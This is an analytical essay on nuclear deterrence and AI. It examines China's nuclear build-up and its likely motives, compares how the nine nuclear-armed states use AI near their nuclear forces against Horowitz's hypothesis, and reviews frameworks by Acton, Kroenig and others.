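States must also plan for what a rival might be able to do later. A missile force takes years to build and lasts for decades, while software can improve in months. A cautious state may therefore build its force to withstand the AI that a rival could have in ten years, even if the rival's current AI can find very little of that force.

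Missile defence also increases the number of weapons a state needs to retaliate. If its rival's interceptors would stop half of its surviving warheads, it needs twice as many weapons to get the same number through. NDU Press' *WMD* (2025), a chapter from the US National Defense University, discusses Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence, as a threat to Chinese and Russian retaliation. It predicts that American interest in such defences will set off a new nuclear arms race and make crises less stable.

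### China's long restraint

The United States and China are the best test of this argument because China stayed close to minimum deterrence for decades and then quickly expanded its arsenal.

A central puzzle in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (Fravel and Medeiros, 2010) is why China accepted nuclear vulnerability for so long. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) uses Chinese-language sources to explain that China's leaders thought of deterrence as the threat to destroy cities. Premier Zhou Enlai said in 1957 that the force "should not be large", and a year later Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany.

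Zhang argues that the size of China's nuclear force has always depended on which country Chinese leaders saw as their main enemy. After border clashes in 1969, that was the Soviet Union. Once they judged in the 1980s that China could strike back at Soviet cities, they stopped expanding the force and stopped producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for warheads. China still had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, but they accepted this because the United States was then close to being an ally.

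In Zhang's account, China's leaders came to see the United States as the country's main adversary after 2011. The existing nuclear force no longer met their old standard of being able to strike back reliably. They decided how large a new force should be during President Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16.

### What China has built

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, gives the most detailed public count. The table combines that count with Zhang's figure for 2019.

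| | Before the expansion | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | About 290 in 2019 | About 620 |
| ICBM silos | 18 | 368 when construction is finished |
| Launchers for the DF-26, a regional missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads | 18 in 2018 | About 300, most of them probably for conventional missions |

Many of China's new silos may be empty. The Pentagon says that China has probably loaded more than 100 of the 320 silos in its three new desert fields, but Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and saw no widespread loading. They can match the Pentagon's warhead estimate to the forces they observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter for SIPRI, estimates that by January 2026 China had placed at most about 34 warheads with operational forces and kept nearly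 all the rest in storage.

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, though it has stopped repeating an earlier projection of about 1,500 by 2035. American forecasts have greatly overestimated China's arsenal before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was only in the low 200s.

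The survivor formula shows how much protection the expansion might provide. In 2016 China had about 45 missiles that could reach the United States. If an American attack had a 90% chance of destroying each one, four or five would survive. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China may now have missiles for more than 300 of its ICBM launchers. With 300 missiles, four or five would survive even if the chance of destroying each one rose to 98.5%.

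The new silos are less useful than this suggests, because an attacker knows exactly where they are. If the United States aimed two modern warheads at each of the 320 desert silos, and each warhead had a 90% chance of destroying its target, only about three silos would survive on average. But the attack would use 640 warheads, about two-fifths of the number New START let the United States deploy. The attacker would also waste warheads on empty silos unless it knew which ones were loaded. Silos therefore help China mainly by using up American warheads, or by holding missiles that China can fire before the attack arrives.

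### Early warning and the no-first-use pledge

China seems to be preparing for early launch. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the Pentagon believes China probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025 and is moving towards launch on warning, which Chinese writers call an "early warning counterstrike". In a 2021 exercise, officers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would hit it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot. It is unclear from the published account whether the unit had a nuclear role.

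*Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), from CGSR, a research centre at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also concludes that China is probably adopting this posture. Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious. They note that China might want to be able to disperse its missiles and launch them quickly in a crisis without planning to fire on warning alone. They also note that the United States and Russia have long had similar systems.

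China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first, "at any time and under any circumstances". CGSR finds that China's doctrine and operations remain consistent with that promise, although its leaders would probably consider breaking it if they faced a threat to their survival. Launch on warning could also lead China to break the promise unknowingly. China would intend to answer an attack that had already begun, but if the warning were false, it would have used nuclear weapons first.

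So far China appears to have used several of the five responses together. It has built more weapons, used mobile launchers and tunnels to hide some of them, given its submarines longer-range missiles, and worked on early warning. It seems much less willing to delegate launch authority. China told other governments in April 2026 that its nuclear command is "highly centralized" under the Central Military Commission, the body that controls its armed forces. Xi has also removed many senior officers, including leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles. Kristensen and colleagues think this makes him unlikely to hand over warheads in normal times.

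### Cunningham on what China thinks deterrence requires

Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, has studied how Chinese strategists think about these choices. She and Taylor Fravel predicted in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) that China would keep its strategy of assured retaliation but respond to improved American counterforce by modestly expanding its arsenal, making its forces more sophisticated and allowing some ambiguity about its no-first-use pledge.

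The United States might not risk a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces if it couldn't be sure that China would treat the attack as non-nuclear. Cunningham and Fravel argued that this ambiguity would let China deter conventional strikes without adding many weapons or provoking a costly arms race. Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have privately claimed a right to use nuclear weapons if such an attack occurred.

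Ambiguity requires almost no resources, but Cunningham and Fravel warned that it could backfire. Chinese strategists thought a crisis with the United States was much less likely to turn nuclear than American strategists did, so China might take a risk without realising how close it was to nuclear war.

They forecast a modest expansion, but the arsenal has more than doubled. Their account of China's aim may still be right, because a state that wants only assured retaliation can decide that it needs far more weapons to achieve it. By Zhang's dating, Chinese leaders were choosing the size of the new force at about the time the article appeared.

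Cunningham's later work helps explain why China didn't expand its nuclear arsenal sooner. According to the MIT Security Studies Program's *Fiona Cunningham* page, her 2025 book describes how China uses cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons and accurate conventional missiles as substitutes for nuclear threats. A state with these tools can put pressure on an enemy while keeping its nuclear weapons for retaliation. But the tools don't help those nuclear weapons survive an attack, so they don't make up for an enemy's better counterforce.

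### Competing explanations for the build-up

Zhang thinks China expanded its nuclear force mainly because American counterforce and missile defences made it fear for the force's survival. In *Chinese Strategic Deterrence Frameworks*, Sundquist (2023) similarly found that worries about American brinkmanship and non-nuclear counterforce had prompted a major modernisation, although most Chinese strategists still considered a secure second-strike capability sufficient. The location of the new silos fits this explanation. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the fields are further inland than nearly all of China's other ICBM bases, and beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles.

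The Heritage Foundation's *China 2035* objects that China kept its arsenal small while the United States and the Soviet Union were building enormous ones. If states simply reacted to each other's weapons, China should have expanded its arsenal then. Zhang would reply that China reacts to the capabilities of its main enemy, and the United States was not its main enemy in the 1980s. This is plausible, but it implies that American technology alone did not cause China's build-up. China had tolerated its vulnerability to the United States for decades, and that vulnerability came to seem intolerable only after political relations changed.

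Status may be another motive for China's buildup. Leveringhaus (2025) describes an unprecedented rise under Xi in the national, social and political value the Communist Party gives to nuclear weapons. This could help explain why China built so many silos in such visible rows, since a state interested only in survival might have spent more on hiding its missiles. But a leader who wanted both prestige and security could have ordered the same silos, so the two motives are hard to separate.

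Regional aims explain some features of China's nuclear buildup that retaliation against the United States doesn't. The DF-26 can hit Guam and all of India but not the American mainland, and the Pentagon thinks China is probably seeking weapons of less than ten kilotons. Lee and Lee, in *Implications of Chinese nuclear weapons modernisation for the United States*, argue that Beijing wants to win without fighting by weakening its opponents' will and their trust in American protection. But Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has only about 100 warheads for regional missiles, so those missiles can account for only part of the buildup.

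Some American officials think that China wants to match the United States. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes a statement that China may do so within four or five years. This seems unlikely for warheads. Even 1,500 Chinese warheads would be less than half of the current American stockpile, and CGSR concludes that parity is probably not China's goal. However, China already has more ICBM launchers than either the United States or Russia.

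Bureaucratic interests probably matter less. The Rocket Force and its suppliers had a lot to gain from new silos, and US intelligence reported corruption so bad that some silo lids didn't work properly. But when Xi replaced the Rocket Force's top two officials in 2023, he chose generals from the navy and air force, and construction continued. That suggests the programme had support well above the Rocket Force. General modernisation explains the replacement of old missiles with longer-range ones better than it explains hundreds of additional silos.

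The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found experts divided over whether China was responding to American threats or pursuing a more ambitious agenda. The evidence best supports a mix of motives, the largest being fear for the survival of China's nuclear force. That fear explains why China invested in silos, mobile missiles, submarines and early warning at the same time. It doesn't explain the regional weapons well, and status or ambition may have made the expansion larger than survival required.

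### How much AI has to do with it

AI is unlikely to have caused the original decision behind the build-up. Zhang dates the decision on its scale to 2015–16, before the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. Kristensen and colleagues list many likely motives for the silos, including protection from a first strike, missile defences, other countries' arsenals and prestige, but AI isn't one of them. A Brookings paper on Chinese views of strategic stability names missile defence and cyber weapons as concerns.

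AI could still have contributed to a broader Chinese fear of American surveillance, since planners worried about their mobile launchers would not need to consider the software and the satellites separately. Bracken's suggestion that China was reacting to AI-directed searches is therefore possible, but the case that it was reacting to American counterforce in general is much stronger.

AI may have more influence on what China does next. China has yet to decide, or at least to reveal, how many silos it will fill, how many warheads each missile will carry and how ready it will keep them. Zhang expects the extent of the build-up to depend heavily on which counterforce weapons and missile defences the United States builds.

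The timing of the build-up also suggests that China may not wait for proof that American AI can find its mobile launchers. Its leaders chose the new force in 2015–16, work on the desert silos began in 2020, and the silo fields were still unfinished in 2026. If they waited for that proof, their response could come ten years too late.

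## How the nuclear-armed states compare

If doctrine shapes what states want from AI, the nine nuclear-armed states should differ in ways that match their doctrines. One claim to test, proposed by Horowitz, is that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. A separate claim to test is that counterforce goals make a state want more AI for ISR.

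### What the two claims predict

Horowitz reasons that AI may offer speed and endurance but be less reliable. A state that already expects to be able to retaliate gains little from the speed, so it has little reason to accept the unreliability. A state that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders may decide that the risk is worth taking. He adds that how heavily a state relies on nuclear weapons compared with its conventional forces matters too. He qualifies his argument with "all else being equal" and describes the evidence about military plans as nascent at best.

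The two claims concern different uses of AI, so a state could score high on one and low on the other:

| | Confident that it could retaliate | Doubtful that it could retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to destroy enemy nuclear forces | Much AI for finding weapons; people keep firm control of warning and launch | Much AI for finding weapons, and risky automation |
| Plans mainly to retaliate | Little of either | Little AI for finding weapons, but risky automation |

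Horowitz's hypothesis would be hard to defend if a confident state let software make launch decisions, or if a frightened state with the necessary technology consistently refused to. The counterforce claim would be hard to defend if a state that only wanted to retaliate put great effort into using AI to track its rival's launchers and submarines.

General spending on AI surveillance is a poor test of the counterforce claim, because armies also want such surveillance for conventional war. Britain, for example, promised in its 2025 defence review to build a "digital targeting web" linking sensors and weapons by 2027, but it has no plan to disarm Russia.

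A state's confidence is even harder to observe. An analyst might infer that Russia is insecure because it built Poseidon, its uncrewed nuclear torpedo, and then use that insecurity to explain why Russia built Poseidon. To avoid this circular reasoning, the analyst needs separate evidence about confidence, such as the size of the state's forces or what its officials said before it built the weapon.

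### The nine states side by side

The warhead figures below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. The nuclear-armed states have about 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles, of which 4,012 are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

Much of the information about AI in American, Chinese and Indian forces comes from *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), which surveys official documents and technical, media and industry reports. Every state's entry in the column on confidence is inferred.

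| State | Warheads (deployed) | Declared doctrine | Posture | Likely confidence in survival | Known AI activity in or near nuclear forces | Pledge of human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 (1,770) | First use possible in extreme circumstances | Submarines, silos on alert, bombers | High | Maintenance, stockpile work, support for planning | Yes, 2022 and 2024 |
| Russia | 4,400 (1,796) | First use possible; conditions widened in 2024 | Submarines, silos, mobile launchers, bombers | Mixed: a large force, but long-standing fear of US missile defence | Poseidon; interest in decision support; the rest is secret | Yes, in some form |
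| China | 620 (perhaps 34) | No first use | Most warheads in storage; probably moving towards launch on warning | Low to medium, probably rising | Reports of AI in missile guidance, radars and early warning | Yes, 2024 |
| France | 290 (280) | First use possible to protect vital interests | Submarines and aircraft | High | Little public information | Yes, 2022 |
| United Kingdom | 225 (120) | First use possible in extreme circumstances of self-defence | One submarine always at sea | High | Little public information | Yes, 2022 |
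| India | 190 (perhaps 12) | No first use, except possibly after a chemical or biological attack | Most warheads in storage; some submarine patrols | Medium | Reports of AI in missile production and ship management | Yes, in some form |
| Pakistan | 170 (none) | First use possible | Warheads in storage, for land-based missiles and aircraft | Low to medium | Little public information | Yes, in some form |
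| Israel | 90 (none) | Secret; does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons | Aircraft, land-based missiles and perhaps submarines (inferred) | High, since no regional rival has nuclear weapons | AI in conventional targeting; nuclear uses are secret | None found |
| North Korea | 60 (none) | First use possible, including if its leadership is under attack | Land-based missiles, many of them mobile | Low | Has tested drones that it says use AI; nuclear uses are secret | None found |

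The column on AI partly reflects how open each government is, so "little public information" does not necessarily mean that a state makes little use of AI. Saalman found that the United States publishes by far the most about AI and nuclear weapons, with China a distant second. A 2022 Indian defence ministry report on military AI covers topics from robots to supply chains but does not contain the word "nuclear".

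Even the better-documented entries are mostly about support work. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI now contributes to developing and operating many NC3 systems. But they report a general assumption that it mainly helps with maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and has no major role in targeting or launch decisions.

Pledges to keep nuclear decisions under human control are also weak evidence of the effect of doctrine, because states as different as Britain and Pakistan have made them. In June 2025 SIPRI counted just over half of the nuclear-armed states as having made such a pledge, and by August 2026 seven had. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* adds that states have no agreed definition of human control.

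### The United States

The United States fits both claims better than any other country. It has worked on AI to recognise targets and to spot preparations for missile launches. It also keeps building weapons suited to counterforce, such as the B61-13, a bomb for use against "certain harder and large-area military targets", the first of which it completed in 2025. Its ability to retaliate is also strong. About 970 of its warheads are on submarines, so almost 100 would remain even if an attack destroyed nine-tenths of them along with every silo and bomber.

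American officials have also been cautious about handing nuclear tasks to machines. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, said he wanted people on board the new B-21 bomber, partly because it would carry nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that AI would speed up human decisions but remain subordinate to human authority. Horowitz thinks confidence in American forces may be one reason senior officials have sounded "far from enthusiastic" about AI in core nuclear tasks.

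Cotton's testimony can also be read the other way, because he did want to speed up decisions, as did General O'Shaughnessy when he asked for a "human on the loop" in missile detection. The United States also keeps its vulnerable silo-based missiles ready to launch on warning. A state can evidently be confident about its forces as a whole but anxious about one part of them, so Horowitz's hypothesis would be more useful if analysts applied it to each part separately.

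There is also some evidence that Americans propose new weapons when they lose confidence in their retaliatory forces. Saalman describes a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warning that AI and new sensors could expose American submarines. The report recommended exploring mobile land-based missiles as an additional retaliatory force. A rich country can buy more weapons instead of turning to risky automation, so lost confidence may be more dangerous in a country that can't afford them.

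### Russia

President Putin approved a new version of Russia's nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024. The 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the very existence of the state. The new one requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. If a non-nuclear state attacked with a nuclear state's support, Russia would also treat it as a joint attack by both. This obviously refers to Ukraine and its Western backers. Kristensen and Korda think the war in Ukraine probably explains the new wording.

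Russia may now also consider using nuclear weapons if it has reliable information that large numbers of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons have taken off and crossed its border. The equivalent condition in 2020 covered only ballistic missiles. Ballistic missiles follow predictable paths, but a mixed raid could involve hundreds of objects moving in different ways, and militaries want AI to do jobs like sorting them quickly. Ukraine often sends large numbers of drones across that border, so the software would regularly have to process raids that partly match this condition but do not call for a nuclear response.

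Of the nuclear-armed states, Russia fits Horowitz's hypothesis least well. It ought to feel secure, because it has about 1,796 deployed warheads, and about 90 would survive an attack that destroyed 95% of them. Yet it has tested Poseidon, inherited Perimeter from the Soviet Union, and talked about deploying uncrewed bombers after 2040.

Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed weapons to its conventional weakness. A state that expects to do badly in a conventional war may have to rely on nuclear weapons sooner. Kristensen and Korda similarly suggest that the mixed performance of Russia's conventional weapons in Ukraine could deepen its reliance on nuclear ones. This argument is plausible, but conventional weakness is different from doubt that Russia could retaliate. If either can explain risky automation, the hypothesis becomes much harder to refute.

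Russian leaders may have both worries. They objected to American missile defences for years before Putin unveiled Poseidon in 2018, so the weapon is not the only evidence of their anxiety. Missile defence is also a convenient justification for a project the navy and its suppliers may have wanted anyway.

### China

The Chinese scholars Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University described a mechanism very like Horowitz's in a 2018 report, which Saalman summarises. They argued that AI could cause instability by making nuclear retaliation less credible, even without preventing it. They wrote that American work on tracking mobile launchers was worrying China and Russia, and that an arms race could push countries into deploying unsafe AI. They listed other responses, including attacks on the enemy's sensors, deception, and data designed to fool its software.

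Building more weapons is another response, and Horowitz notes that larger arsenals might reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI. China's build-up could test this idea. If it is right, China should grow more cautious about risky automation as it becomes surer that its force would survive an attack. The early signs are unclear because China is working on early warning and rapid launch while it adds weapons.

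### France and Britain

Both claims imply that France and Britain, whose small forces are based mainly on submarines, will have little dangerous or counterforce-related AI. The British submarine on patrol carries about 40 warheads. France has a similar submarine force and about 50 aircraft that can carry nuclear cruise missiles. There is no public sign that either country has automated nuclear warning or launch, or is using AI to hunt for Russian mobile launchers as part of a disarming strike.

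Britain may be less confident in its submarine-based nuclear force than it appears. Kristensen and Korda report that submarine patrols have lengthened from 60–70 days in the 1970s to 150–200 days in recent years, which may have contributed to accidents, operating errors and staffing problems. Britain has also gone more than a decade without a successful test launch of its submarine-launched missile, although the 2024 test failed because of test equipment attached to the missile.

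The British government may worry about such problems, but it has relied on traditional measures. It is building four new submarines, has raised its warhead limit from 225 to 260, and plans to buy 12 aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs. France is also adding nuclear-capable aircraft, and in March 2026 President Macron announced that France would increase its number of warheads. In July 2025 the two governments declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, possibly including submarine patrols.

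Concern about Russia and doubts about American protection explain much of this. Still, both countries can strengthen their ability to retaliate in several ways without giving software more authority, roughly as Horowitz would expect. But they are weak evidence for his hypothesis, because their wealth, democracy or alliance with the United States might also explain their caution.

### India and Pakistan

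India's official doctrine dates from 2003. According to Saalman, it combines a "credible minimum deterrent" with no first use and a promise of massive retaliation, but keeps the option of a nuclear response to a major chemical or biological attack. Only a political council chaired by the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The government also reviews alternative chains of command for retaliation, so its published plan is for others to take over if India's leaders are lost.

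Some analysts suspect that India wants to be able to do more than retaliate. Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, wrote in 2016 that India might conceivably strike first if it were certain that a nuclear-armed enemy was about to launch. In 2019 the political scientists Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang argued that India was acquiring accurate missiles, surveillance systems and missile defences beyond what it needed to retaliate against cities, and might be seeking a counterforce option against Pakistan. Sceptics reply that these systems also have conventional uses, or are meant for China, and that India has kept its no-first-use pledge.

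The size of India's stockpile supports those who doubt that it could carry out a nuclear counterforce strike on Pakistan. Pakistan has about 126 land-based launchers. Aiming two warheads at each would take about 252, which is more than India's entire stockpile of 190, and would leave none to deter China. India could reduce the number of nuclear warheads it needed by attacking launchers while they were together in their garrisons, or by using conventional missiles. In May 2025 it used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear roles, but both sides took care to limit the conflict.

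If India has counterforce ambitions, it would presumably want AI to find Pakistani launchers, but public sources can't confirm that it does. Official Indian documents describe AI mainly for guarding borders, fighting terrorism and conventional war. However, a drone that watches the Pakistani border for infiltrators could also watch for missile vehicles. South Asian Voices (2026) argues that India's changing nuclear posture is aimed mainly at China but also lets India compete with Pakistan in taking risks during a crisis. Pakistan could therefore misread India's purpose, even if Indian leaders are clear about it themselves.

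Pakistan has better reasons than most states to doubt that its weapons would survive. It has no nuclear missiles at sea yet, and many Indian missiles could reach it in less than ten minutes. Horowitz suggests that a state with such doubts might be more tempted by automation. Yet Pakistan keeps its warheads apart from their launchers. Until it changes this practice, at least in a crisis, automatic launch would gain it almost nothing, because crews would still have to fetch the warheads.

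India may also be starting to keep some warheads and missiles together in peacetime, as its use of sealed missile canisters and submarine patrols suggests. This should make India more confident that it could retaliate and so, by Horowitz's reasoning, less interested in risky automation. But it would also remove a safeguard, because the delay in joining warheads to missiles limits the harm from a mistaken warning or order.

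Proximity gives leaders in South Asia less time to decide, but SIPRI points out that it might also make a state hesitate to use nuclear weapons, because fallout could drift back over its own territory. Pakistan's first major response to the 2025 conflict, announced that August, was an Army Rocket Force for conventional missiles. The force gives Pakistan's leaders a conventional option to use before they consider nuclear weapons.

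### North Korea and Israel

North Korea comes closest to the frightened state in Horowitz's hypothesis. It has about 60 warheads and no nuclear missiles in service at sea. South Korea's published strategy includes destroying North Korean missiles before launch and retaliating against North Korea's leaders with conventional weapons. North Korea responded in September 2022 with a law that requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system for its nuclear forces.

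The law does not define "automatically". The word could refer to a machine like Perimeter, but officers with standing orders could also launch without sensors or software, and there is no public evidence that AI is involved. Standing orders are dangerous too, since an officer who lost contact with Pyongyang because of a power cut might conclude that an attack had killed Kim Jong Un. North Korea's case therefore supports the idea that fear of losing the leadership encourages risky launch arrangements, though it does not yet show that this fear leads to risky uses of AI.

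South Korea provides some support for the counterforce claim even though it has no nuclear weapons. A strategy of hitting missiles before launch requires constant surveillance, and South Korea has put five military reconnaissance satellites into orbit, four of them with radar. The satellites fit the claim as it applies to ISR, but they alone don't prove a special demand for AI.

Israel fits both claims loosely. No regional rival has nuclear weapons, so it should face little pressure to automate nuclear retaliation. It has repeatedly used conventional weapons to attack other countries' nuclear programmes, including Iran's in 2025, and it uses AI heavily in intelligence and targeting. But most of that AI supports its conventional wars, and Israel reveals nothing about its nuclear command system.

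### Other explanations

Horowitz thinks regime type may matter. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers and promote officers for loyalty instead of skill. Remotely controlled and automated weapons let a small group of loyalists do work that would otherwise require thousands of people. In nuclear forces, an autocrat may fear that officers would refuse to launch, and software would leave fewer people able to disobey. Horowitz therefore expects autocracies to accept more risk from AI in their nuclear systems than democracies would.

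This fits Russia and North Korea, but the same distrust could also lead an autocrat to avoid automation. A ruler who fears a coup may not want hackers, or the engineers who write and maintain the software, to have a route to nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders reportedly considered a fully automatic retaliation system and rejected it. Democracies have also accepted serious risks. During the Cold War, for example, American presidents gave officers advance authority to launch nuclear weapons.

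Technical ability is a simpler explanation for some of the differences. The United States and China have the best AI and many satellites to supply it with data. North Korea may want AI that can detect an attack, but it has no network of early-warning satellites to provide the data. If a state avoids automation because it lacks the equipment, its restraint is not evidence about its confidence or doctrine, and could end once it gets the equipment.

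Alliances probably affect both doctrine and the use of AI. The United States has promised to defend dozens of countries, and those promises are one of the main arguments for having counterforce options. Britain draws its submarine missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy, and it signed the 2022 pledge jointly with the United States and France. Some of the similarity between the three countries may come from shared technology and diplomacy rather than from separate decisions about how safe their weapons are.

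Organisational caution may be the strongest alternative to Horowitz's hypothesis. Armed forces want reliable weapons under their own control, and they struggle to test AI. Horowitz considers this testing problem a major obstacle to the use of AI in the American military. If caution explains how states use AI, all nine should keep it in support roles, however confident they are in their ability to retaliate. Kristensen and Korda assume that roughly this is happening now. But caution may not last. Horowitz sees the greatest danger when officials are enthusiastic enough to deploy AI before its safety problems are solved, and a frightened state might reach that point sooner.

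### How much nine cases can prove

If Russia and North Korea are the two states that accept risky automation, and Russia, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea are the five that doubt they could retaliate, then both risk-takers are in the doubtful group, as Horowitz's hypothesis predicts. But two states picked at random from the nine would have a 28% chance of both being in that group. The comparison is also generous to the hypothesis because it counts North Korea, whose law may not involve machines, as a risk-taker.

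The table shows the same calculation for two other ways of dividing the states, and for the case where only Russia counts as a risk-taker.

| Group that should take more risks | States in the group | Chance of the match by luck, with Russia and North Korea | Same chance with Russia alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that doubt they could retaliate | 5 | 28% | 56% |
| Autocracies (Russia, China and North Korea) | 3 | 8% | 33% |
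| States outside NATO | 6 | 42% | 67% |

Any of these matches could easily be a coincidence. Regime type fits slightly better than confidence, but only because its group contains fewer states. Reclassifying one country can also change the result. If Russia counts as confident because of its large arsenal, each group has one risk-taker and the evidence for the hypothesis disappears.

Secrecy makes the problem worse, since a single leaked document about Pakistani or Israeli launch procedures could change the count. The nine states are also not independent cases, because Pakistan's choices depend on India's, India's on China's, and China's on those of the United States.

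The counterforce claim is better supported, but mainly by the arithmetic of finding hidden weapons. Comparing countries adds only a little support. The United States has the strongest counterforce tradition and the most visible work on AI for finding targets, but it also has the most money, the best technology and the most open government, any of which could explain why that work is the most visible.

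Horowitz's hypothesis is reasonable and fits most of the public evidence, with Russia as a partial exception. Tracking changes within one state would test it better than comparing all nine, because a state's regime type, geography and alliances usually stay much the same while its confidence rises or falls. China is one such case, and Pakistan is another because India has struck bases where Pakistan may keep nuclear forces. The hypothesis will look weaker if Pakistan responds with submarines and better hiding places than if it keeps warheads on missiles and gives software a larger part in deciding when to fire them.

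## Judging doctrine and technology together

A state's declared doctrine is a poor guide to how it will use AI. France and Russia both say they might use nuclear weapons first, but only Russia has built an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. A list of a state's AI capabilities isn't enough either, because the same image-recognition software could help it attack an enemy's launchers, check how well its own are hidden, or count launchers under an arms control treaty. The software's effect on the risk of war depends on what weapons the state could fire at the launchers it finds, and on how the enemy reacts.

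### Acton's case-by-case approach

In his paper on technology and doctrine, from about 2016, Acton pokes fun at arguments over whether a weapon is "stabilizing". With only slight exaggeration, he says that hawks approve of a weapon if their own country is building it and disapprove if another country is, while doves disapprove of everything. He wants analysts to examine how each weapon individually could lead to unintended escalation.

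Dispersing mobile missiles in a crisis protects them but can look like preparation for an attack, so Acton suggests keeping some launchers dispersed all the time, as several states do with submarines. Similarly, he thinks that if China stops planning to ride out an attack, keeping some missiles on permanent alert would probably be safer than putting them on alert in a crisis. Permanent alert slightly raises the risk of an accidental launch, but it avoids sending an alarming signal when tensions are already high.

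Better protection for a state's own weapons can also have drawbacks. North Korea's mobile and submarine-launched missiles may make its leaders less afraid of losing their arsenal. But if they also believe they can hit American cities, they may feel safer attacking South Korea with conventional weapons. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox.

Acton argues that the danger in a crisis depends mainly on whether leaders believe their forces would survive, and that states tend to rate their own forces as less survivable than their adversaries do. American officials sometimes dismiss Russian and Chinese fears as paranoid or insincere. Acton's best evidence that Russia's fears are real is that it bought submarines and mobile launchers, when it could have matched American numbers much more cheaply with missiles in silos.

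He also warns that a weapon meant for one rival can alarm another. India builds long-range missiles mainly to reach China, but they add to Pakistan's fears. AI could easily have the same effect. If the United States trained software to find North Korean launchers, China would have good reason to ask how well it could find Chinese ones.

### Kroenig on who holds the technology

*Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (Kroenig, 2021) objects that most studies imagine two identical states and ask whether a new weapon would tempt either to strike first. Kroenig compares technology to fire, which bakers and arsonists use differently. He expects the United States and its allies to use new technology to defend the international order because they benefit from it. In his view, Russia and China want to change that order and might use a military advantage to seize territory in Eastern Europe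 or Taiwan. The United States would probably feel obliged to respond, and the war could turn nuclear.

On this view, AI can raise the risk of nuclear war even if it has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Software that controls swarms of cheap drones might do so if it led a leader to expect a quick invasion. This view is a useful correction to studies that consider only whether nuclear forces would survive.

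Kroenig is less convincing when he suggests that the same technology is mostly safe when the United States has it. He notes that the Soviet Union started 13 of its 17 Cold War crises with nuclear-armed opponents, which suggests that a state's aims matter. But Soviet leaders in the early 1980s feared American missile accuracy whatever Washington meant to do with it. Aims can also change faster than weapons. In *Optimal Deterrence*, written before New START expired, Acton says that Canada and Denmark have reasonably interpreted some of President Trump's statements as military threats to their territory.

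Kroenig also rejects the idea that a state would start a nuclear war because it must "use or lose" its weapons, arguing that leaders in a crisis always have other options. He is right that deliberately starting a nuclear war would be an extreme choice, but some of the other options are also dangerous. A frightened government might disperse its launchers, issue nuclear threats or give junior officers the authority to fire, and Acton thinks any of these could lead to further escalation.

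The theory of war that Kroenig relies on gives another reason to worry about AI. In that theory, states fight when they disagree about which of them would win, so an obvious imbalance of power can be safer than equality. But a lead in software is less obvious than a large lead in submarines. Kroenig accepts that new technology can make the balance of power more uncertain, and this would be true whichever country was ahead.

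He concludes that democracies should invest more in new technology, deny it to Russia and China, and negotiate arms control mainly to preserve the current distribution of power. Russia and China would have little reason to sign an agreement with that purpose.

### Studying technologies together

*Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky, 2022) criticises the literature for treating AI, quantum technology and space weapons in separate studies, even though armed forces will use them together. Press similarly criticises arms control advocates, who he says often test the first version of a sensor on its own and find that it can't work. He wants them to judge whole systems of sensors instead, like the one that tracked Soviet submarines in the Cold War.

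Several modest improvements can have a large combined effect. Suppose an attacker can locate 80% of a rival's 100 launchers and destroy 90% of those it locates. On average, 28 launchers survive. Locating 90% instead would cut this to 19, and destroying 95% of the located launchers would cut it to 24. If neither rate improved, interceptors that stopped half of the surviving missiles would let 14 through. With all three improvements, only about seven missiles would get through, far fewer than one would expect from studying any one of them alone.

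But defenders can combine technologies too. If tunnels and decoys meant the attacker could locate only 50% of the launchers, about 26 missiles would get through despite the better weapons and interceptors. A study that combines all the attacker's improvements but omits the defender's is as misleading as one that considers a single sensor.

Durkalec and colleagues also point out that the available technology changes during a war. They divide an escalating conflict into five decisions, from whether to send a nuclear signal to whether to begin an all-out nuclear war. By the later decisions, an enemy may have destroyed some satellites, and a cyber weapon that works only once may already have been used. Their framework allows technology to help or hurt at every stage, so it is more useful as a checklist than for predicting what will happen.

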